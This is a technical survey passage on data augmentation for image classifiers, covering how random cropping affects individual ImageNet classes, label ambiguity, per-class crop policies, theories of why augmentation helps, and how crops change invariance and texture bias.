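If a photograph shows both a gown and a mortarboard (the flat academic cap) but is labeled only "academic gown", a network that answers "mortarboard" is marked wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues asked how much of the reported harm came from marking such answers wrong. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks at each of ten settings, with the smallest crop ranging from 8% to 99% of the photograph. For every class, they measured how far the accuracy at 8% fell below the best accuracy at any setting. They then rescored the same networks with ReaL, a set of labels from 2020 that lists all the plausible answers for each validation image, and counted any of those answers as correct.

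For the 50 classes with the largest losses, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. Accuracy on "barn spider" had fallen from 63% to 47% in their networks under the original labels, but under the new labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

The shrinkage from 5 points to 1 makes cropping look somewhat less harmful than it is. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 50 classes for their losses under the original labels, and classes chosen for extreme results on one measure usually look milder on another. Accepting any plausible answer also hides some real changes, because a network keeps its score if it stops recognising gowns and names the cap instead. Volkov and colleagues point out that this kind of scoring is permissive, so they also test networks on cut-outs that contain a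 single labelled object.

Kirichenko and colleagues then examined which confusions become more common with strong cropping. They looked at the most affected non-animal classes, where labels are especially unreliable, and sorted the confusions by how close the two classes are in meaning and how often they share an image. In the table, label overlap is the share of images with one of the two labels that also have the other.

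| Type of confusion | Share of confusions | Example | Label overlap | Rise in confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained (related kinds of object) | 53% | frying pan taken for wok | 9% | 3.4 points |
| Co-occurring (objects often seen together) | 21% | academic gown taken for mortarboard | 72% | 18.4 points |
| Ambiguous (nearly the same meaning) | 16% | sunglass taken for sunglasses | 87% | 13.0 points |
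| Unrelated | 10% | bath towel taken for pillow | 0% | 4.4 points |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake, but taking a towel for a pillow is an error that relabelling cannot remove. Presumably a tight crop of either object can show only a patch of pale cloth. Since fine-grained confusions make up more than half of the total and mostly involve classes that rarely appear in the same image, cropping does real harm to some classes, though less than the first reports suggested.

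### Why the remedy is to change "car" and not "wheel"

Balestriero and colleagues tried to protect the classes that random cropping harms by cropping only the classes that gain from it, but the harmed classes still lost accuracy at the same pace as before. They suggested that cropping most of the training set biases the whole network, including its predictions for classes that were never cropped.

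Kirichenko and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. In their example, a crop of a wheel photograph usually still shows a wheel, so its label is still correct, but a tight crop of a car photograph can show a wheel and keep the label "car". The network then classifies photographs of wheels as "car", which lowers its accuracy on the "wheel" class.

Suppose that in each pass through the data, the network is trained on 100 close-ups of wheels from the class "wheel" and, with mild cropping, 20 from the class "car". If it cannot distinguish the two sources, its loss is lowest when it gives "wheel" a probability of 100/120, or 83%. If stronger cropping raises the number from "car" to 150, the best probability for "wheel" falls to 100/250, or 40%, and the network predicts "car". If an engineer then stops cropping the wheel photographs, the 150 misleading close-ups remain, and some of the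 100 correct ones may disappear. Cropping the car photographs more gently reduces the number of misleading close-ups.

To find the classes with the same role as "car", Kirichenko and colleagues counted each class's false positives, the images of other classes that the network wrongly assigns to it. They picked the 50 classes whose false positives had increased most with strong cropping. Removing random crops from these classes would have increased their false negatives, the images of a class that the network fails to assign to it. So for each of the 50 classes, they chose the crop limit with the smallest total of false positives and false negatives. All other classes kept the usual limit of 8%.

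| Cropping policy | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest crop 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Smallest crop 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| No random crops for the classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Gentler crops for the 50 classes with the most added false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Their policy raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.4 points and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. Gentler cropping of every class would recover slightly more than twice as much on the affected classes, but would lower average accuracy by 2 points. Withholding crops from the affected classes made accuracy on them much worse, as the car and wheel account predicts. With a vision transformer, changing the cropping for only 10 classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

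To use this method, an engineer must first train networks at many crop settings to find out which classes to change. Kirichenko and colleagues also chose the classes and measured the gain on the same validation images, so the gain on new photographs may be smaller. When they instead briefly retrained a finished network under the new policy, which takes less computation, accuracy on the affected classes fell to 53.4%.

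### Harm to groups of images

Accuracy can still be poor on particular kinds of images when it is good for the class as a whole. A network may recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them, and then fail on a duck standing in a wood. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests networks on such unusual pairings of subject and background. Heavy augmentation unexpectedly gave lower accuracy on the worst-affected group than mirroring and random crops did. Accuracy on validation images was about the same with both methods, so the heavily augmented networks had not simply learned too little.

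*Corner Cases* (2025) compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without augmentation with one trained using a recipe that includes AutoAugment, mixup and CutMix. The recipe raised accuracy in three of four groups of test images and lowered it in the fourth, regardless of object size. The paper suggests that accuracy fell because standard augmentation does not account for misleading cues such as backgrounds and may even strengthen them.

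RandAugment caused no such harm on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), accuracy on the worst-served group was 83.9% with RandAugment and 83.8% with ordinary training. Mixup lowered it to 82.7%. The effect evidently depends on the policy and on the cues in the dataset, so engineers have to measure it for each group they care about.

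Adversarial training can also widen the gaps in error rate between classes. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) measured the standard deviation of error rates across ImageNet's classes. It rose from 15.7 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 17.8 after adversarial training. With the ReaL labels, it rose from 12.8 to 15.2, so ambiguous labels do not explain the change.

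### When correct labels do harm

Even copies with perfectly correct labels can increase the error on new inputs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved this for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their example has three inputs and one training example. With simple numbers filled in, let the true rule be

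y = x₁ + x₃

so that x₂ has no influence. The training example is (0, 0, 1), whose correct label is 1. Many sets of weights fit it. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, a preference similar to that of weight decay. This gives the weights (0, 0, 1), and the prediction is x₃.

Now add an altered copy, (1, 1, 0). Its correct label is 1 + 0 = 1, the same as before, so the alteration is label-preserving. To fit both examples, the third weight must be 1 and the first two must add up to 1. The smallest sum of squares splits them equally, and the prediction becomes

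½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃

The weight on x₁ has moved towards its true value of 1, but x₂ now has a weight it should not have. Which change matters more depends on how much x₁ and x₂ vary in new data. Suppose they vary independently around zero, with variances λ₁ and λ₂. The mean squared error is then λ₁ without the copy and (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 with it, so the copy increases the error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. If both variances are 1, the copy halves the error, from 1 to 0.5. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 9, it raises the error from 1 to 2.5.

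The data did not determine how to divide the weight between x₁ and x₂, so the preference for small weights did, regardless of which inputs vary most. Adding another copy, (1, 0, 0), also with the correct label 1, would force the first weight to be 1 and the second to be 0, which is the true rule. Raghunathan and colleagues proved in general that copies with correct labels are safe if the examples and copies together determine every weight, or if all inputs vary equally and independently.

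The same thing can happen when fitting a curve. Raghunathan and colleagues used a staircase as the true function and a few points on it as training data. A straight line through the points approximated the staircase well. They then added copies of the points, shifted slightly sideways but at the same height, because each step is flat. The smoothest curve through all the points followed the steps where there were data but was far from the staircase at the ends, where there were few points.

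*Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) shows theoretically that augmentation increases the uncertainty of what a model learns, whether or not the labels contain errors.

These results prove that harm is possible, but not that it is common in image networks. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that training with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.1%. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy, but the drop shrank as they added training images. The harm in the regression example also shrinks with more data, because each additional independent example leaves less of the solution to be determined by the preference for small weights.

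## Why training on altered copies improves accuracy on new images

On photographs, augmentation usually helps more than it harms. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, random crops raised test accuracy even though the network labelled every training image correctly with or without them. Many settings of the network's weights fit the training images perfectly, and the crops must have changed which one training found.

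Researchers have proposed four explanations for why training on altered copies improves accuracy on new images. The copies may act as extra data. Averaging over them may reduce the effect of chance in which photographs the training set contains. They may act as a penalty on certain weights. The randomness may also steer training towards solutions that are more accurate on new images. Each explanation needs an assumption, and some of these assumptions are false for ordinary crops.

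### How many photographs a policy is worth

Geiping and colleagues measured the value of augmentation in photographs. They trained ResNet-18 on between 1,000 and 192,000 images from CINIC-10, with and without augmentation, always for 60,000 steps. Accuracy on test images closely followed a curve of the form

f(x) = a · x^(−c) + b

where x is the number of real training images and a, b and c are fitted constants. Since accuracy rises with x, a is negative, and b is the level that accuracy approaches with unlimited data. If f_ref is the curve for ordinary training and f_aug the curve for a policy, the policy is worth

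v(x) = f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x

extra images. To compute v(x), one reads off the accuracy of the augmented network at x images, finds how many images ordinary training needs for the same accuracy, and subtracts x. TrivialAugment, combined with mirroring and crops, was worth about 100,000 extra images to a network trained on 50,000.

Values this high are rough estimates because the largest reference run had 192,000 images. When Geiping and colleagues compared accuracies directly instead of using the fitted curves, the same policy made 48,000 images as useful as 192,000, a gain of 144,000 that is right at the edge of the measured range. The smaller values are more reliable. Mirroring alone made 48,000 images as useful as about 90,000, and mirroring with crops made them as useful as about 182,000.

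How many extra real images an augmentation is worth depends on the size of the training set and on the network. TrivialAugment's benefit peaked at around 50,000 images and then fell quickly. Mirroring had a smaller peak benefit but kept helping up to about 350,000 images, according to curves extrapolated well beyond the available data. Wider versions of ResNet-18 gained more from TrivialAugment. A Swin transformer, which has many design features meant for images, gained much less than the more general ConvMixer, apparently because a specialised design already has some of what augmentation supplies.

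### Diversity and consistency

TrivialAugment helps small training sets more than large ones because its altered copies differ a lot from one another (they are diverse) but do not closely resemble the images the network will be used on (they are not very consistent).

Geiping and colleagues used stored copies to separate the effects of consistency and diversity. Replacing each photograph with one altered copy leaves the number of images unchanged, so any loss of accuracy comes from inconsistency. Training on 48,000 copies altered with TrivialAugment, mirroring and crops gave the same accuracy as training on only about 34,000 real photographs. When every photograph was turned upside down, the 48,000 images were worth about 2,400 real ones. Storing more copies of each photograph added diversity, which more than made up for the loss from TrivialAugment, mirroring and crops: two copies of each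 photograph were worth about 63,000 real ones, four copies 95,000 and eight copies 137,000. Mirrored copies were almost perfectly consistent, but their benefit levelled off after four copies because mirroring gives only two versions of each photograph.

How much a policy helps also depends on the test. In this table, a value of 1 means that training on 48,000 CINIC-10 images with the policy gives the same accuracy as training on 48,000 without it.

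| Policy | One stored copy, CINIC-10 test | Fresh copies, CINIC-10 test | Fresh copies, CIFAR-10 test | Fresh copies, CIFAR-10-C test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Mirroring and crops | 0.99 | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Upside down, half the time | 0.68 | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Brightness, contrast and hue | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.08 | over 100 (extrapolated) |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.40 | more than any number |
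| TrivialAugment, mirroring and crops | 0.70 | about 4 | about 7.6 (extrapolated) | more than any number |

"More than any number" means the fitted curve for ordinary training levels off below the augmented network's accuracy. A network learns little about blurred photographs from a larger set of mostly sharp ones.

The same column shows that the standard recipe of mirroring and crops reduced the value of the data to a quarter on corrupted test images, although it nearly quadrupled that value on ordinary ones. Blur raised the value on corrupted images and lowered it on ordinary ones. Changing brightness, contrast and hue slightly hurt results on the CINIC-10 test, presumably because the training photographs already covered the lighting in the test photographs.

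Altered copies can improve accuracy even when they could never occur in the test, so they must do more than stand in for photographs that someone could have collected. Geiping and colleagues showed this with ten CIFAR-10 pictures, one from each class. Every training and test image was a rotation of one of the ten, and the network had to identify the original picture. Mirroring or cropping a picture never produces a rotation of it, so none of the altered copies could appear in the test. Mirroring still reduced the test error, and cropping reduced it by much more.

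### Averaging over the versions of a photograph

A training set is a random sample of all possible photographs, and a different sample would have produced a different network. Statisticians split the resulting error into bias, which remains after averaging over all possible samples, and variance, which comes from the particular sample drawn. Chen and colleagues proved that averaging over altered versions of the images lowers the variance without changing the bias. Their proof assumes that altered images are exactly as common as the originals. For mirroring, a horse facing left would have to be as likely as the same horse facing right.

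Take a fixed network, and let ℓ(x) be its loss on a random photograph x and ℓ̄(x) its average loss over all versions T(x) of that photograph. Then

Var[ℓ(x)] = Var[ℓ̄(x)] + E[Var_T ℓ(T(x))]

Var[ℓ̄(x)] is the between-image part, which comes from some photographs being harder than others. E[Var_T ℓ(T(x))] is the within-image part, which comes from some versions of the same photograph being harder than others. Averaging over all versions removes the within-image part and leaves the between-image part.

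With mirroring, each photograph has two versions. Suppose that their losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ both have variance V and that the correlation between them is ρ. Then

Var[(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2] = (V + V + 2ρV)/4 = V · (1 + ρ)/2

If two versions of the same image have correlation ρ = 0.8, their average has 0.9 times the original variance V, because averaging removes some of the variation within the image. Using 11% more photographs would have the same effect, since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of independent photographs. Each additional version helps less. With k versions and correlation ρ between each pair, the variance is V · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which never falls below 0.8V. Collecting 25% more photographs would therefore reduce the variance as much as making an unlimited number of such copies.

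These figures are far below the measured exchange rates. Storing each of 48,000 CINIC-10 photographs together with its mirror image was worth as much as having 1.89 times as many photographs. The factor would be 2 if a mirrored photograph were as good as a new one. Variance alone could explain this result only if the correlation were about 0.06.

The comparison is loose, because test accuracy isn't proportional to the variance of the loss. The gradient also matters more than the loss, since training uses the gradient to change the weights. Chen and colleagues showed that the exact gain depends on how much the gradient varies among versions of the same image. A horse facing left and the same horse facing right may be equally hard for a network to classify but require quite different changes to its weights.

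Most alterations satisfy the assumption only approximately. Few real photographs look like TrivialAugment's output, for example. Chen and colleagues proved that in such cases averaging adds some bias while it removes variance. The balance depends on how much the versions of an image differ and on how far the altered images as a group lie from the originals. This fits the way TrivialAugment's benefit fades as the training set grows. Variance shrinks with more data, but the bias that a policy adds stays, so a policy that improves accuracy at 50,000 images can reduce it at a million.

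This trade-off may be milder in practice. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) gives a formula for the test error of networks in which only the last layer learns. The formula covers augmentation policies that produce copies unlike the data or change the label. In experiments on synthetic data, augmentation often reduced variance substantially without a steady rise in bias. This happened when the network's fixed layers did not match the true rule behind the data, as is normal in real applications.

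### Augmentation as a penalty

Penalties on the weights are an older way to reduce variance, and augmentation can produce the same effect without anyone adding a penalty. The simplest case is regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum w·x of the inputs and the loss is the squared error. Suppose each copy adds noise n to the inputs, independent for each input, with mean 0 and variance σ². The loss on one copy is

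(w·(x + n) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·n) + (w·n)²

On average over the noise, the middle term is zero because n has mean zero. In (w·n)², the products of noise on different inputs average zero and the squares average σ², so

E_n[(w·(x + n) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Training on noisy copies therefore gives the same solution as training on the originals with a penalty on large weights. Statisticians know this as ridge regression or Tikhonov regularisation, and weight decay is the same kind of penalty.

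The penalty can help when two inputs measure the same thing, such as two thermometers recording the same temperature. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) give the same predictions, but their squares add up to 4 and 2 respectively, so the penalty is smaller when both thermometers are used. Using both is better if each has a small error of its own. But the penalty can also make a weight too small. If the true rule is y = 2x, x has variance 1 and σ² is 0.25, training minimises (w − 2)² + 0.25w², which gives w = 1.6 instead of 2.

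Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. If the noise is small, a network with output f(x) trains on approximately

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x) is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. For a weighted sum, ∇f is simply w, and the formula reduces to the ridge penalty. The full expansion also contains a term with second derivatives, σ²(f(x) − y)∇²f(x), which can become arbitrarily negative and would make a bad penalty. Bishop showed that training can ignore it. Near the best solution, f(x) is close to the average correct label, so the error f(x) − y averages to about zero. What remains is pressure on the network to keep its output nearly constant in the immediate neighbourhood of each training image.

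A crop or a change of brightness is neither small nor independent from pixel to pixel. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, derived the penalty for a weighted sum under any random alteration whose average is the original image. For each training image, it is

wᵀCw

where C is the covariance matrix of the alteration, which records how strongly each pixel changes and which pixels change together. Independent noise gives C = σ²I and the ridge penalty again. Suppose instead that each copy adds one random amount s to every pixel, as a crude change of brightness. The penalty is then Var(s) · (w₁ + … + w_d)², for d pixels. It is zero when the weights add up to zero, however large they are, so the model can compare pixels freely but pays for responding to overall brightness. A policy thus selects which kinds of sensitivity the model gives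 up.

Lin and colleagues call the general effect spectral regularisation, after the spectrum of the data, the list of variances along its main directions. With uncorrelated inputs and plenty of data, the penalty multiplies the weight on an input of variance λ by

λ/(λ + c)

where c is the strength of the penalty on that weight. Noise with σ² = 1 has c = 1 for every input. An input with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 1%. Noise therefore suppresses inputs that barely vary. Random masking sets each input to zero with probability β and scales up the others to preserve the average. Its c is λβ/(1 − β), so every input keeps the same share, 1 − β, whatever its variance. Cutout has a similar levelling effect.

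Levelling can harm regression when there are more weights than examples, because the model can no longer use the variances to identify which inputs carry the signal, and its bias rises. It does less harm in classification. If masking makes every weight 10% smaller, a numerical prediction is 10% too small, but a classifier that depends only on whether the sum is positive gives the same answer. Lin and colleagues also found that masking and Cutout gave similar errors over a wide range of strengths, whereas the ridge penalty needed more careful tuning.

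For mirroring, a short calculation shows the penalty for any network trained on squared error. If the network's outputs for a photograph and its mirror image are p and q, and the correct output is y, the average loss is

½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² = ((p + q)/2 − y)² + ((p − q)/2)²

For p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and y = 1, both sides equal 0.13, of which 0.09 is the error of the average output and 0.04 is a penalty for giving two different answers. The penalty is zero only when the network gives the same output for this photograph and its mirror image.

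### Randomness in training and flat minima

Fresh crops also keep the gradient varying from batch to batch, because the network almost never trains on the same image twice. Without augmentation, a large network eventually fits all its training images, and the gradient becomes small and steady.

Many researchers think that such noise leads training to flat minima, which are solutions where the loss stays low if the weights change a little. In a narrow valley of the loss, noisy steps keep pushing the weights out. Flatness may improve accuracy on new images because the loss on those images, as a function of the weights, resembles the training loss with its valleys slightly shifted. At the bottom of a narrow valley, a small shift raises the loss a lot.

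Geiping and colleagues measured gradient noise and flatness for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They measured noise as the standard deviation of the gradient across batches at the end of training. They measured flatness by moving the weights in random directions and recording how far the weights could move before the loss on the original images reached 1.

| Training method | Gradient noise | Flatness |
|---|---|---|
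| No augmentation | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Mirroring and crops, fresh copies | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| Mirroring and crops, several fresh versions of each image per batch | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| Mirroring and crops, four stored copies | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Mirroring and crops, four stored copies in the same batch | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| TrivialAugment, mirroring and crops, fresh copies | 31.3 | 20.1 |

More noise was associated with flatter solutions. In further runs, networks trained without augmentation also found flatter solutions as the training set grew, and strong augmentation reached the same flatness with far fewer images. Among the weaker policies, flatness closely tracked the number of extra images a policy was equivalent to.

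The stored copies don't fit this pattern. Networks trained on four stored copies ended in slightly sharper minima than networks trained without augmentation. Yet in the CINIC-10 experiments, four stored copies made with mirroring and crops nearly tripled the value of the data. The two measurements come from different datasets, but together they suggest that flatness doesn't explain most of the gain. Fresh copies add some further gain, which flatness may explain.

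In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer a theory in which flatness comes from the altered images rather than from noise in the gradient. They argue that a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to the weights. Take a model with one weight, w = 2, and one input, x = 5, which give an output of 10. Raising x to 5.5 gives 11, and so does raising w to 2.2. If the loss is low for every x from 4.5 to 5.5, it must also be low at x = 5 for every w from 1.8 to 2.2. Yoo and Yoon prove a version of this for general networks and use it to derive an upper limit on the error under distribution shift. This limit falls as the region of low loss grows.

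The proof assumes that the augmentation policy can produce every image within some distance of the original. Random noise on each pixel meets this condition, but mirroring and cropping don't, because they give a CIFAR-10 photograph only 162 isolated versions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A brightness change doesn't meet it either, because it only moves the photograph along a single line. In their experiments, Yoo and Yoon checked a weaker condition, which is that some copies lie close to the original, regardless of direction.

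They tested AugMix, RandAugment, and three other policies. PixMix mixes other pictures into the photograph, while DeepAugment and StyleAug change the photograph's look by passing it through an image-generating network. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100. Lower sharpness means a flatter minimum.

| Policy | Copies within distance 0.5 of the original | Sharpness | Error on corrupted images |
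|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.37 | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 1.87 | 42.6% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 1.67 | 46.6% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 1.40 | 35.1% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 2.38 | 62.3% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 3.39 | 70.9% |

The policies with almost no nearby copies gave no gain, as Yoo and Yoon predicted. The ImageNet results are better evidence, because DeepAugment does produce nearby copies there, and it lowered the error on corrupted images from 69.4% to 56.7%. Yoo and Yoon also say that denser coverage brings larger gains, but their own figures contradict this. PixMix has far fewer nearby copies than AugMix, yet training with it led to flatter minima and lower error. On another of their three measures of flatness, DeepAugment had the flattest minima of all on CIFAR-100, despite its high error.

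StyleAug is another exception. It produces no nearby copies, yet it had the highest accuracy on PACS, at 83.7% compared with 79.8% for ordinary training. PACS tests networks on objects in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches or cartoons. Training on copies in new styles helps prepare a network for this, so the extra-data explanation accounts for the result better than flatness does.

### A limit based on what the network remembers

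A network that depends heavily on the particular photographs in its training set is likely to do worse on others. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, measure this dependence as mutual information, the amount that one random quantity reveals about another. They consider the gap between the average loss on new, unaltered images and the loss on the altered training images. For m photographs with n alterations each, they prove that the gap is at most

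R · [√(2·D) + √(2·I_data/m) + √(2·I_alt/n)]

with the last term averaged over the photographs. R describes how widely the loss can vary and is ½ for a loss between 0 and 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the altered images as a group differ from the originals. I_data is the information that the trained network contains about the photographs, and I_alt is the information it contains about which alterations the program happened to draw.

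Bouyahia and colleagues relate all three quantities to the greatest distance an alteration can move an image. If that distance is small, D and I_alt stay small, but the network can still memorise its training photographs. Larger alterations reduce memorisation but increase the mismatch with real images, so moderate alterations work best according to the formula. In experiments with small rotations and shifts of handwritten digits and clothing pictures, the formula's value followed the measured gap.

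The limit can be a very loose guarantee. Suppose the photographs show shop signs, whose text is never reversed in reality, and the policy mirrors half of them. The divergence D is then log 2 ≈ 0.69, and its term alone adds ½ · √1.39 ≈ 0.59 to the limit, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. A good network might handle both kinds of image almost equally well. Rotations can also make I_alt infeasible to compute exactly for a large network, so the limit is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing a policy.

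### Building the invariance into the network

If augmentation worked only by teaching invariance, a network that is invariant by design would do at least as well without it. Geiping and colleagues built three versions of ResNet-18 that give the same output for a photograph and its mirror image. The first averages its results for the two images, the second processes the same one of the two whichever it receives, and the third uses filters with the symmetry built in. They compared these with an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on randomly mirrored photographs.

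All three invariant networks were more accurate than an ordinary network trained without augmentation. On small and medium-sized training sets, though, an ordinary network trained with mirrored copies was more accurate still, and the invariant networks caught up only as the number of photographs grew. Training on mirrored copies must therefore do more than make a network invariant. Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to flatter minima, an advantage that fades with more data.

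Research on molecules has found a similar pattern. A molecule's properties don't depend on its orientation, and chemists can either build this symmetry into a network or train the network on randomly rotated copies. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compares the two approaches using the same architecture and settings on QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules. The error of the network with built-in symmetry fell faster as the training set grew. With little data, however, the network trained on rotated copies was sometimes more accurate. We would expect the opposite if the main drawback of augmentation were the data needed to learn the symmetry.

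How well augmentation compares with building symmetry into the network depends partly on computation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how rigid bodies interact. Networks with built-in symmetry made better use of limited data, but augmentation closed the gap with enough training passes. At every fixed amount of computation tested, the networks with built-in symmetry performed better. An engineer with few examples and plenty of computing time therefore loses little by using augmentation, but one with limited computing time may lose more.

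Invariance learned from altered copies is also less reliable than invariance built into the network. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. As training went on, the networks' outputs for the four rotations of a digit became more alike, but their outputs for the four rotations of a picture of clothing became less alike. The networks had learned to ignore rotation in digits, but not in images generally.

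Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging a network's outputs over several altered versions of each test image, even if the network was trained with augmentation. The calculation for mirroring shows why this helps, since the average output has a loss of 0.09, while the two separate outputs have an average loss of 0.13. For any convex loss, the loss of the average output is no higher than the average loss of the separate outputs. This includes the usual logarithmic loss when the outputs being averaged are probabilities.

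Exact averaging during training gave a less clear result. On pictures of clothing, it reduced gradient noise and training loss, but the network overfitted. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because it compares one fixed network with and without averaging. Training with averaging produces a different network, which may be worse.

### Compatible and competing explanations

Most of these explanations can be true together. An exchange rate measures the size of the gain but doesn't explain its cause. A penalty on the weights is one way to reduce variance, because smaller weights depend less on which photographs are in the training set. The pressure towards invariance is itself a penalty, as the calculation for mirroring shows. However, the experiments rule out the claim that invariance alone produces the gain.

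Studies disagree about whether the noise from fresh random alterations helps. Geiping and colleagues argue that it does, because it leads to flat minima. Fort and colleagues argue that noise from drawing different photographs can help but noise from drawing different alterations does harm, which would explain why test accuracy rose when each batch contained several versions of each photograph. In the flatness measurements, using several versions per batch reduced the gradient noise from 24.7 to 15.7 and the flatness from 16.3 to 11.9, almost back to the level without augmentation. If noise and flatness were the main source of the gain from augmentation, accuracy should have fallen.

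The two groups used different networks and training settings, so flatness could matter more in one case than in the other. A direct test would be to train on several versions per batch and measure flatness and test accuracy in the same runs. For now, lower variance has stronger support because it explains why stored copies and several versions per batch each help, while flatness explains neither result.

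## What the network learns from crops and lighting changes

An engineer who trains a network on random crops usually expects it to respond the same way wherever an object is and however large it looks. Higher test accuracy doesn't prove that this has happened, because altered copies can improve accuracy in other ways. Researchers have to check directly by comparing what the network computes for an image and for an altered version of it.

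### Measuring invariance

In 2021, Bouchacourt and colleagues made this comparison for ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. They used the embedding of each image, which is the list of numbers a network computes just before its final layer. Their measure of invariance to an alteration T is

Inv = (b − d(f(x), f(T(x)))) / b

where f(x) is the embedding of the image x, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The baseline b is the distance between the embeddings of two randomly chosen images, one of them altered by T. If that distance is 0.8 and brightening the horse photograph moves its embedding by 0.2, the invariance is 0.75. A value of 1 means that the embedding keeps its direction. A value of 0 means that the alteration changes it as much as swapping the photograph for another one would. Without the baseline,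 a network that gives all images similar embeddings would appear invariant to everything.

Most of the invariance came from the photographs themselves. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and lighting. Adding random resized crops and mirroring increased invariance to shifts only slightly and invariance to size hardly at all, although these crops vary an object's apparent size greatly. Training made the networks less invariant to rotation and shearing than they had been with random weights.

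ImageNet shows horses in many positions and lighting conditions, but rarely upside down, so ignoring rotation does little to help a network recognise them. To test this kind of explanation, Bouchacourt and colleagues took pairs of photographs from the same class and looked for alterations of one that made its embedding more similar to the other's. No single alteration worked for all classes. The best alteration for each class raised the similarity by 3.4% on average, and in 78% of cases it changed colour or lighting rather than geometry. For fabrics such as velvet and wool, the best alteration was rotation, which makes sense because cloth has no right way up. Training had also made the networks more invariant to the alterations that ranked highly in this search.

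Giving each class its own augmentation policy did not significantly improve accuracy on ImageNet. The search covered only simple image operations, so it could not detect variation such as a horse turning its head.

A network can have low measured invariance and still give an altered image the same label, because its final layer may ignore some of the directions in which an embedding moves. For size, however, there is separate evidence from Touvron and colleagues, who found that accuracy depends on how large objects look in the test images.

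### Which part of a random crop helps

Bouchacourt and colleagues separated the effects of position and size by training ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different kinds of crop.

| Training images | What varies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Central crop of fixed size (no augmentation) | nothing | 63.5% |
| Central crop of random size | size | 67.8% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random place | position, within narrow limits | 67.9% |
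| Shift of up to 30%, then a central crop of fixed size | position | 69.1% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then a central crop of random size | position and size | 69.3% |
| Random resized crop | position and size | 70.05% |

Shifts alone gave 86% of the improvement from the full crop, which is surprising because a convolutional network partly handles shifts by design. That design makes the network's internal responses move with the object, but the embedding can still change. An untrained ResNet-18 was less invariant to shifts than an untrained vision transformer.

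In the table, varying only the size gave two thirds of the improvement, so size may matter too, and its gains overlap with those from position. Both kinds of crop also hide parts of the picture, which may explain some of the benefit. Training on incomplete objects could improve accuracy without making the network much more invariant to position or size.

### Texture and shape

Hiding parts of an object can also change which cues a network uses. A tight crop of the horse photograph may show the coat but not the outline. If many crops are like this, texture becomes a more reliable guide to the label than shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether random crops have this effect.

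They used a set of 1,200 images by Geirhos and colleagues that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. If the network answers "knife", it has used shape, and if it answers "elephant", it has used texture. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

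Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on either central or random crops. With central crops, the network gave the shape answer for 16.3% of the images and the texture answer for 41.1%, a shape bias of 28.4%. With random crops, the figures were 11.7% and 48.4%, a shape bias of 19.5%. Shape bias also fell by 5 to 9 points in three other convolutional networks. Random crops still raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 70.7% to 76.6%, so texture is evidently a useful cue for classifying ImageNet images.

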